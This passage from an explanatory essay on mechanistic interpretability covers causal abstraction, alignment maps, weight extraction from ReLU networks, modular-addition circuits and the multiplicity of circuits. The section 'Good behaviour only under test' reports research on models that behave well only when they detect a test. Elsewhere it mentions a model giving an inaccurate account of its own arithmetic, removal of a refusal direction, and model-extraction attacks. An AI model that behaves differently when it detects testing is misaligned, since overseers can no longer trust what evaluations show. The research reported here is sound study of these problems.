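The match with the three-gate circuit holds only for binary inputs and the activations they produce. Suppose we use the base (1, 1, 0, 1) again but force units A and B to 200 and 0, values no binary input produces. The differences are then 200 and 1, and the network outputs 0.01, meaning "not alike". The circuit outputs "alike" when both pairs are unequal, so the translation has to exclude such values. If we replaced the gates with ones that compare any two numbers, the match would extend to all whole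 numbers up to 199 but break at 200, where the network starts making mistakes.

An algorithm can thus describe a network correctly over one range of inputs and interventions but not another. The accuracy score also depends on which interventions researchers sample. If they draw all their numbers at random between 0 and 1, two numbers are practically never equal, so an algorithm that always answers "alike" would score as well as the real one.

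### Variables spread over several units

Researchers rarely find such neat groups in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues give a small example of what can happen instead. Two units store the binary numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ in coordinates that have been turned by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The value of $x_1$ is spread across both units. To change $x_1$ from 0 to 1 without affecting $x_2$, we have to add 0.94 to the first unit and subtract 0.34 from the second. But if we rotate the coordinates back, each number has its own axis again and we can change it separately.

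Distributed alignment search automates this. Researchers choose an algorithm and calculate what it would output after an interchange intervention. They then train an alignment map, which converts the network's activations into new coordinates, so that swapping a few of those coordinates makes the network give the same output. They keep the network's weights fixed during this training. The map must be reversible because the swapped coordinates have to be converted back into activations before the rest of the network can run.

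Geiger, Harding and Icard report that this method succeeded on a network trained to compare pairs. No direct grouping of the network's units matched the three-gate circuit, but a grouping did match after they rotated the activations in a hidden layer. They therefore propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable re-description of the network. Whether a network meets this criterion depends heavily on which re-descriptions count as suitable.

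### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers have worried about a similar freedom in saying which program a physical system runs. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that a system runs a program if we can match its states with the program's so that both go through the same sequence.

Putnam later argued in 1988 that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a program alternates between two states, P and Q. A rock lying in the sun warms up slightly, so its physical state is a little different every second. We can use "P" for the states it is in during odd-numbered seconds and "Q" for those in even-numbered seconds. The rock then goes through the sequence P, Q, P, Q. John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that, on such a view, the wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar. If every rock and wall runs every program, saying that a brain or a neural network runs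 one is not informative.

David Chalmers replied that the match has to include what would have happened in other circumstances. A program determines what follows each of its states, including those it never enters in a given run, whereas our labels for the rock cover only the states it went through. Chalmers also required that the program's state have several components, that each component be matched with a separate part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among those parts mirror the program's rules.

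Geiger, Harding and Icard see causal abstraction as a precise version of this answer. Matched interventions test what would have happened, and separate groups of variables correspond to separate parts. The test can reject an algorithm that has the right outputs, as it did for the equality network.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free enough

But that success does not carry over to every network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the triviality problem returns if researchers may use any reversible alignment map they like. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

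- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some choice of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

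Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The interventions considered are interchange interventions, including ones that reuse the results of earlier swaps.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Different inputs always produce different activations, so a layer's activations identify the input, and from the input we can calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm. The map puts the values of the variables assigned to that layer in their own coordinates and stores the information it needs about earlier variables in the spare coordinates. When someone replaces a coordinate's value, the inverse map has to produce activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's new answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses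 the network to output the result.

The theorem doesn't apply to the equality network because the network breaks the second assumption. Its first layer gives the same output for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which is what ruled out the rival algorithm. Language models probably satisfy this assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding, and they cite evidence that trained models come close to doing so.

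Even when such a map provably exists, it can be hard to find. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a version of the equality task and tried to match them with an algorithm that copies the first of the four items and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map they tried. They suspect that their maps were too small, because the first item seems to be identifiable from the activations.

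### Perfect scores from untrained models

Their most striking experiment tested Pythia models, which come in several sizes and at many stages of training, on indirect object identification, the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the algorithm outputs "Juana". If we swap in the variable's value from a text where the first person named is the giver, the output should change to "Kristi".

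Sutter and colleagues used small, invertible neural networks as alignment maps. With these maps they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after full training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task.

Untrained models still don't run the algorithm under the strict definition, which requires an algorithm to match a network's outputs without any intervention too. If the base and the source are the same text, the swap changes nothing, because the map and its reverse cancel out. The model then gives its usual answer, which is no better than a guess before training. The theorem also doesn't cover untrained models, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

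The experiment does establish that a perfect score can come from the map rather than the model. A network with random weights still passes on information about which name came first. A powerful map can learn to read that information and write activations that produce whichever name the algorithm requires. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the model does the task without the map. But that check would not help with a trained model that does the task well. The theorem applies to such a model, so incompatible algorithms could all pass.

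### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is partly justified because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for tasks ranging from arithmetic to judging whether a statement is true.

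But allowing only linear maps can change what researchers conclude. In Sutter and colleagues' trained equality networks, linear maps matched the two comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while non-linear maps matched them almost perfectly in all three. The third layer may have already combined the two comparisons into an answer, or it may still store them in a form that no rotation can separate, and linear maps alone can't show which.

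Networks can also store information non-linearly. In small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, Csordás and colleagues found that the direction of an activation vector encodes a symbol, while its size encodes the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but most searches have used linear maps, so this is rather weak evidence that there are none. Results from linear maps can also be misleading. Sutter and colleagues sometimes obtained a higher score with a linear map than the language model achieved on the task unaided, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

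Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training. The largest map, with eight layers, was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, even before that point. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on, and a linear map came close only at the end of training. Training the model therefore made the algorithm easier to find, as we would expect if the model was gradually learning to implement it.

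This comparison is more informative than any single score, but nobody knows how much accuracy should justify an extra layer in the map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activations. They proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They call the problem of choosing a map the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network does, unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to it, and there is no principled way to choose a point in between.

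A third approach is to require a closer match between the algorithm and the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which version of causal abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stricter version, in which every function in the algorithm must correspond to its own arrangement of low-level functions. In the equality network, for example, gate $E_1$ would correspond to the weighted sums and ReLUs of units A and B. They leave open how often typical cases of causal abstraction meet this condition.

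A stricter test would not remove the need to choose a map. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit in which one gate records whether the first pair of inputs is equal but has no influence on the output. Another gate takes all four inputs and computes the final answer directly. Most people would say that this circuit does not work by comparing two comparisons. But we can always work out the second comparison from the final answer and the first comparison. If we use the second comparison as a new variable, the re-described circuit is exactly the three-gate circuit that compares two comparisons, and even a very strict test will accept it.

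To make the first pair "unequal" in the re-described circuit, we have to set the idle gate to 0 and also rebuild the other gate so that it outputs the opposite of whether the second pair is equal. This is strange because the intervention itself adds the mechanism we claimed to have found.

### Judging an algorithm by its predictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this odd circuit implements the three-gate algorithm in a minimal sense. If explaining something means knowing how to control it, they see nothing wrong with the match, because the re-description specifies exactly which changes produce which results. They take the same view of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, that a network may implement a great many algorithms but few of them are good explanations of what it does.

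They argue that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in situations we have not observed. They imagine a child who can say whether two pairs of pictures are alike, where one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If she is really comparing the two comparisons, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If she fails, we should conclude that she learned something narrower. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task.

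The untrained Pythia models do poorly by this standard. Sutter and colleagues repeated the name experiment, training the alignment map on one set of names and testing it on another, and accuracy on the new names was low. The map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read and change the variable.

But predictive success also comes in degrees. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the non-linear maps did work on test examples that were not in the training data, and the researchers say they do not yet know why. Whether a map predicts successfully therefore depends on how different the new inputs are, and there is no rule for how different they should be. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task. They also think that predicting how a network will respond to further training requires knowing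 how it learns, which an algorithm for its present behaviour does not include.

Judging an algorithm by how well it predicts a network's behaviour can also conflict with what we ordinarily mean by a mistake. The equality network makes a mistake on inputs like (200, 0, 1, 0) if its rule is to compare the pairs, but it never makes one if its rule is to check whether one difference is more than 199 times the other.

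Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can say a network misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one. They suggest two possible reasons to do so. The less accurate algorithm may be simpler, and simpler algorithms may usually predict better. Or the network may belong to a larger system that treats certain outputs as errors and tends to correct them, as continued training might. Neither reason helps much here, because the rule about differences predicts the outputs better for numbers above 199, and people set these weights by hand, so no training process is moving the network towards equality.

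## Does knowing what a network does tell us how it does it?

Suppose we can't see the equality network's weights but can run it on any numbers we like. If we also know that it is a ReLU network, we can learn a lot about its insides from its outputs.

### Recovering weights from outputs

A network with a single unit shows how this works. Let it compute

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$$

The output is 0 until $x$ reaches 2, and then rises by 6 each time $x$ increases by 1. We can find the bend at 2 and the new slope of 6 by trying different inputs. But $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$ has the same bend and slope, so we can't tell from the outputs which of the two networks we have.

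We can change the weights of any ReLU network without changing the function it computes. For example, we can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, or renumber the units in a layer. These changes matter little, because each unit still responds to the same inputs. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that a network's outputs often determine its weights, apart from changes like these.

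Their method locates each unit's boundary, the set of inputs where the unit switches on or off. In a network with two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line, and the line's equation gives the unit's incoming weights, up to scale. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because the earlier unit starts or stops contributing there. The straight lines therefore belong to the first layer, and the size of each bend gives a weight between two layers. The proof requires that the network's formula changes at every boundary and that the boundaries of connected units cross. It excludes some exceptional networks, which random weights would almost never produce.

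Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared the problem to breaking a cipher by choosing the messages it encrypts. They measured how sharply the output bends at a point:

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon) + f(x-\varepsilon) - 2f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

The change in slope is zero wherever the function is straight. For the one-unit network it is 6 at $x = 2$, which is the product of the weights going into and out of the unit. The bend alone doesn't show on which side the unit is active, so the attacker has to work that out separately. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can allow for its effect and treat the second layer as the first. Carlini and his co-authors used about three million queries and less than an hour to recover a 100,000-parameter network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The copy's output never differed from the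 original's by more than about 0.00000003.

They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output, a single number computed to about sixteen digits. Later researchers relaxed some of these conditions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of units. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a method that lets an attacker who sees only the network's chosen label recover its function up to a constant factor.

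Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models Without Known Architecture Assumption*, also recovered the architecture. They guessed how many units a layer had and raised the guess one unit at a time. If the guess was three too high, the weights they recovered for the next layer ended in three zeros.

A few million queries can determine what a network does on infinitely many inputs only because the attacker already knows what kind of function it computes. Inferring the weights from behaviour therefore starts with an assumption about the internals, that the network consists of ReLU layers. Carlini and colleagues consider this the one assumption their attack cannot do without. Language models don't satisfy it, because attention is not piecewise linear. They also take tokens as input, so an attacker with ordinary access cannot change an input by a tiny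 amount.

Some ReLU networks leave more open than order and scale. The output unit of the equality network has weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. If we replace them with 2, 0, −1.99 and 0.01, the output stays the same on every input, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1) = d_1 - d_2$$

and the second layer computes all four of these quantities. But the two versions differ in a way that matters to anyone looking for a mechanism. If we delete unit B of layer 2 from the original network, it wrongly answers "alike" on (3, 3, 5, 9). In the new version that unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so deleting it changes nothing. We could know the output on every possible input and still not know whether the network depends on unit B.

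This network is hand-built, but Rolnick and Körding show that a network with random weights also has some chance of having this kind of extra freedom.

Even a complete recovery yields only weights, and someone still has to work out the algorithm from them.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Without an assumption about what is inside a system, its behaviour is compatible with far more mechanisms. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations as sensibly as a person does. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine is not intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking, and that behaviour therefore does not determine whether a system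 is intelligent.

Nobody could build this machine, because there are far more sensible conversations than atoms to store them in. Block's argument does not require that anyone could, since he only wanted to show that behaving intelligently and being intelligent are different things. But storage limits matter when we study a real network. The equality network has 36 weights and is right on all 1.6 billion combinations of whole numbers up to 199. Ordinary computer numbers are far too short for 36 of them to hold 1.6 billion separate answers, so the network cannot be looking them up. Behaviour and size together can rule out a lookup table, though they do not tell us which more compact procedure the network uses.

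Success on new inputs can also count against memorisation, because a table of the training examples has no answers for inputs outside it. In a 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that with twelve numbers 10 + 3 = 1. As *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts, the model trained on only 30% of the possible pairs but eventually got the other 70% right too.

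### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. The network cannot add angles directly, because it stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. But it can multiply coordinates and combine the products, using rules such as

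$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and discovered another, which they called the pizza. It starts with the same circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre of the circle from 15° to 195°. The pairs 5 and 8, and 0 and 1, also add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

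The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Both algorithms give every candidate answer $c$ a score and choose the highest. If $w$ is the angle between successive numbers, the scores from one circle are

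$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the network less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add with 59 numbers instead of 12. One was an ordinary transformer. In another, they fixed the attention, which removed the easiest way to multiply coordinates. On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the clock formula only about 75%. With only three circles left, the second network got 91.4% of sums right, while the ordinary transformer still got them all. In the clock algorithm, small changes to the coordinates of $a$ and of $b$ generally affect the scores differently. The researchers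 found the same in the ordinary transformer, but in the second network the two changes had almost identical effects.

Part of this evidence came from the networks' outputs, since the two give the same answers but different scores. A user who saw only the answers could not tell the networks apart, but the scores would provide a good clue. How much behaviour reveals about mechanism therefore depends on how much detail we record.

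Knowing a network's architecture doesn't reliably tell us which algorithm it uses either. When Zhong and colleagues varied a network's width or the strength of its attention, the network could switch abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and others used algorithms that didn't involve a circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both carry out a looser version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each circle provides something like a blurred remainder. A neuron is active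 for a band of neighbouring positions on its circle, which narrows down the answer, and only the correct answer fits the bands on all the circles well. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further, reporting that clock networks have the same disc-shaped internal arrangement as pizza networks, and that their scores also depend on $a - b$. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their coordinates together, had an arrangement shaped like the surface of a ring. But the older names remain in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the clock and the pizza as alternative solutions and credits later work with unifying them, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* describes the standard transformer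 as running the clock algorithm.

This disagreement is partly about how finely to classify algorithms. If McCracken and colleagues are right, knowing that a small network of this type adds correctly gives us good reason to think that it combines several blurred remainders, but much less reason to think that it multiplies coordinates.

Even the safer inference can fail for a network with different training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, calculates with hours, days and months. The model first does ordinary addition and then converts the result. For example, to find the month five months after October, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to 3, for March. The small transformers solve the same kind of problem without ever computing a sum like 15.

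### Equal performance with different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two systems whose outputs match exactly, including their scores. Each system has four units, which are on or off and make random errors. In the recurrent system, each unit takes input from the other three and usually turns on if an odd number of them are on. The feed-forward system is a chain in which each unit usually copies the one before it.

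The experimenter sets one unit and reads an output two steps later. In both systems, the output matches the input about 58% of the time, whatever state the other units were in. In the chain, this is the chance that two unreliable copies in a row are both right or both wrong. In the recurrent system, the signal travels through three units at once, and the influence of their starting states cancels out. The experimenter can't distinguish the systems with any number of these trials, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

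He and colleagues chose this pair because the systems differ in integrated information, which is roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. The recurrent system has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. A contested theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but the researchers use it only as a test case for measurement.

The match holds only for outputs read after two steps. He and colleagues prove that, for every recurrent network and any delay we choose, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs after that delay. The two need not match at other delays, so an experimenter who could also read the outputs at other times might be able to tell the systems apart without looking inside.

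The researchers next studied 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each, trained to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were right on every sequence. The researchers then applied interchange interventions, replacing the values of a set of hidden units with values from a run on a different beginning. The smallest set that made the final answer match the other beginning more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

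So perfect performance does not determine how many units carry the information. It is less clear that the networks use different algorithms. The counts depend on the 90% threshold, and in one network the count fell from four to three during training because the best set of three units reached that threshold. The counts also treat units individually, whereas all 30 networks might store the same quantity along a single direction, spread over two units in some networks and four in others.

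The results for language models are similar. A study by He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other chance events in training. All six preferred the right name over the wrong one on at least about 99% of prompts. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs at the last word carry the answer. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five needed two each. GPT-2 small was trained differently, so the seed cannot be the whole explanation for that difference. But with a threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

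### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Suppose the claim is true of the actual mechanism $m$. It would be false of many other possible mechanisms, and some of these might produce nearly the same experimental results. The information distance $D^*$ measures how well the best choice of experiments separates $m$ from the nearest of them:

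$$D^* = \max_{w} \inf_{m'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_m \,\|\, P^a_{m'}\big)$$

Here $m'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, $w_a$ is the share of trials that use experiment $a$, and $P^a_m$ gives the probability of each result of that experiment if the mechanism is $m$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a result favours $m$ over $m'$ on average.

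If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data from these experiments can establish the claim. That is the situation with the recurrent system and the chain when the experimenter reads only the output after two steps. If $D^*$ is positive, let $\alpha$ be the risk we accept of asserting a false claim. Any method that is sure to establish the true claim eventually then needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

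trials. For example, suppose we claim that swapping a certain pair of attention heads works more than 90% of the time, and accept a 5% risk of error. If the true rate is 95%, $D^*$ is about 0.017 and we need at least 180 trials or so. If it is 91%, we need at least 5,200. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

The researchers tested this on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using three tasks: choosing a name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. They searched for promising sets of heads and estimated in a pilot study how well each set worked. Before running the real test, they wrote down claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice" and predicted a range for the number of interventions each claim would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number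 of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, and the target was 80%.

The number of certified claims is less impressive because the researchers wrote down only claims that the pilot study had already supported. The accurate cost predictions are better evidence for their theory. The certificates also clearly improve on measuring each set's success rate on a batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, that method accepted claims 38% of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

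The audits found more differences between models that perform similarly. In one family, recalling a capital took exactly two attention heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in a smaller model and a larger one. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate. The team also certified that removing a single direction from the activations stops five of the models from refusing most harmful requests.

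Such a certificate establishes that some small set of heads carries the answer, or that refusal depends on some direction. It doesn't establish what the heads compute, since two models could both need exactly two heads and use them quite differently.

### Asking the model

A language model can also describe how it reached an answer, but its description may not match the method it used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, includes a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output on a particular input. One path through the model estimated the size of the sum, while a parallel path determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model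 how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Attribution graphs rely on a simplified substitute for parts of the model, so they may leave things out. Still, the mismatch between the model's description and its circuits is easy to explain. Training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, and learning to predict that text does little to train a model to describe its own circuits. The model would probably have given the same explanation whichever method it used, in which case the explanation is not evidence for any particular method.

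A fairer test is to ask a model about something it could not have learned from text. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, by giving randomly chosen weights to features of the options. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports. But anyone could estimate the weights by watching the models choose. The reports therefore described the models' behaviour, in this case how their choices depended on the options, and may have revealed nothing about the steps the models used to compute those choices.

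Anthropic later tested reports about internal states more directly by adding a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. This suggests that some of a model's reports depend on its internal state, but noticing a concept is much easier than describing how it adds numbers.

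### Good behaviour only under test

Safety testers usually see only a small part of a model's behaviour, in a finite number of test conversations, and want to know how the model will act in others. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that such tests cannot distinguish a model that always acts well from one that acts well only when it detects a test. He calls this normative indistinguishability.

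His theorem assumes that testers observe the model in only finitely many situations. It also assumes that the possible models include some whose behaviour depends on a signal that a test is under way, and that two different models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The proof uses the fact that the probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If two models give every reply the same probability throughout the tests, each possible test record is as likely from one as from the other, and so is any score calculated from the records.

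The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption. If two models behave identically in every tested situation, the tests cannot distinguish them, whether or not either model can detect a test. For example, the equality network and a flawless network both give correct answers on every combination of the digits 0 to 9, and neither detects that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs exist as a direct result of the limits of finite testing, and he presents the theorem as conditional, not as proof that alignment is impossible to verify.

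The gap between tested and untested behaviour is much harder to close when a model can detect tests. Testers who try enough numbers may happen to find the unusual ones that a network fails on, but a model that responds to signs of testing will keep passing, however many tests of the same kind they add. Santos-Grueiro simulated an agent crossing a grid with lava. In tests there were always guardrails, and the agent took a safe route whenever it saw enough of them. It failed in 0.008% of test runs, about as often as an agent that was always careful. When half the layouts had no guardrails, it failed in 48% of runs, while the careful agent failed in 0.024%.

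He programmed the agent to do this, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often training produces it. He also fine-tuned a small language model to switch between two harmless responses depending on whether its instructions announced a test, which shows that such a model can exist.

The theorem is about inferring a model's behaviour in all situations from its behaviour in tests, and it applies whether or not we care about mechanisms. It also assumes that the two models match in every test, including any that look like ordinary use. If testers can disguise some tests well enough, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will sometimes reveal this by misbehaving during one.

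Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour can change between testing and use. Let $I$ be the amount of information that the model's input gives about which of the two is happening, assuming both are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any kind of response can differ between them by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

With $I$ measured in natural units, a leak of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points. If nothing leaks, the model must respond the same way on average in both settings. But $I$ covers everything the model sees, including the questions, so testers can bring it close to zero only by making their tests resemble real use in every respect.

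Testers can draw useful conclusions about a model without identifying its full behaviour. If they test it on 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use, under conditions it can't distinguish from real use, and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in a thousand such conversations. They would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million, and the estimate would no longer hold if people began to use the model for something else.

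## Can one network have several correct mechanistic explanations?

Even if we can read every weight of a network and change any activation, there may be more than one correct explanation of how it does a task. Researchers often write as if there were only one. Wang and colleagues, for example, set out to discover "the circuit" that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis and give a counterexample. They found two subnetworks that both do Wang and colleagues' task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%.

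Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can uniquely determine its parameter values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations, defining an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use. Under the paper's definition, two explanations of the same behaviour, found with the same search strategy, are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

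### Two ways to search

One strategy, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own and then interpret its parts. The other, "what-then-where", is to pick an algorithm and then look for activations that play the role of its variables.

Méloux and colleagues tried both on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

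For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1", whose value matches the neuron's activation on every input. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

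For the second strategy, they took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate steps, testing candidates with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, not counting narrower versions of the same mapping, and each formula had at least one. Because these mappings only sort the activations of chosen neurons into 0 and 1, the result does not depend on the very flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

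One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron can take more than two values. In another XOR network, one neuron is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when they differ. If we count the neuron as on above about 0.78, it is on unless both inputs are 1. If we count it as on above 0.99, it is on only when the inputs differ, so it already computes XOR.

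The criteria exclude many candidate explanations, but they can leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them had a valid mapping in that second network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations under the first strategy and 8 under the second. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

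Training a network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose to four, after which the researchers found no significant change. They had expected the decrease, because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity.

It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which are much larger than these networks but also have far more to do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not arise in large models, but argue that anyone who thinks it doesn't should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

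### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence like "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", the models had to copy the earlier sequence by predicting "D". The researchers made sequences from words ranging from rare to very common to test whether the models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

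They extracted circuits with ACDC, a program that removes a connection whenever doing so hardly changes the model's output. They ran it on each of the five models with three sets of sequences for each of four word-frequency bands and three for a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words was unrelated to word frequency. Circuits from different frequency bands shared 36.6% of their combined connections, and circuits from different samples of the same band shared only 38.5%.

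To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started from the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did practically as well as a full circuit.

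Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program picks from a set of interchangeable circuits, and they call the apparent differences "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling an answer memorised in training after another. In the six models where separate tests had confirmed that the two rules used different components, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

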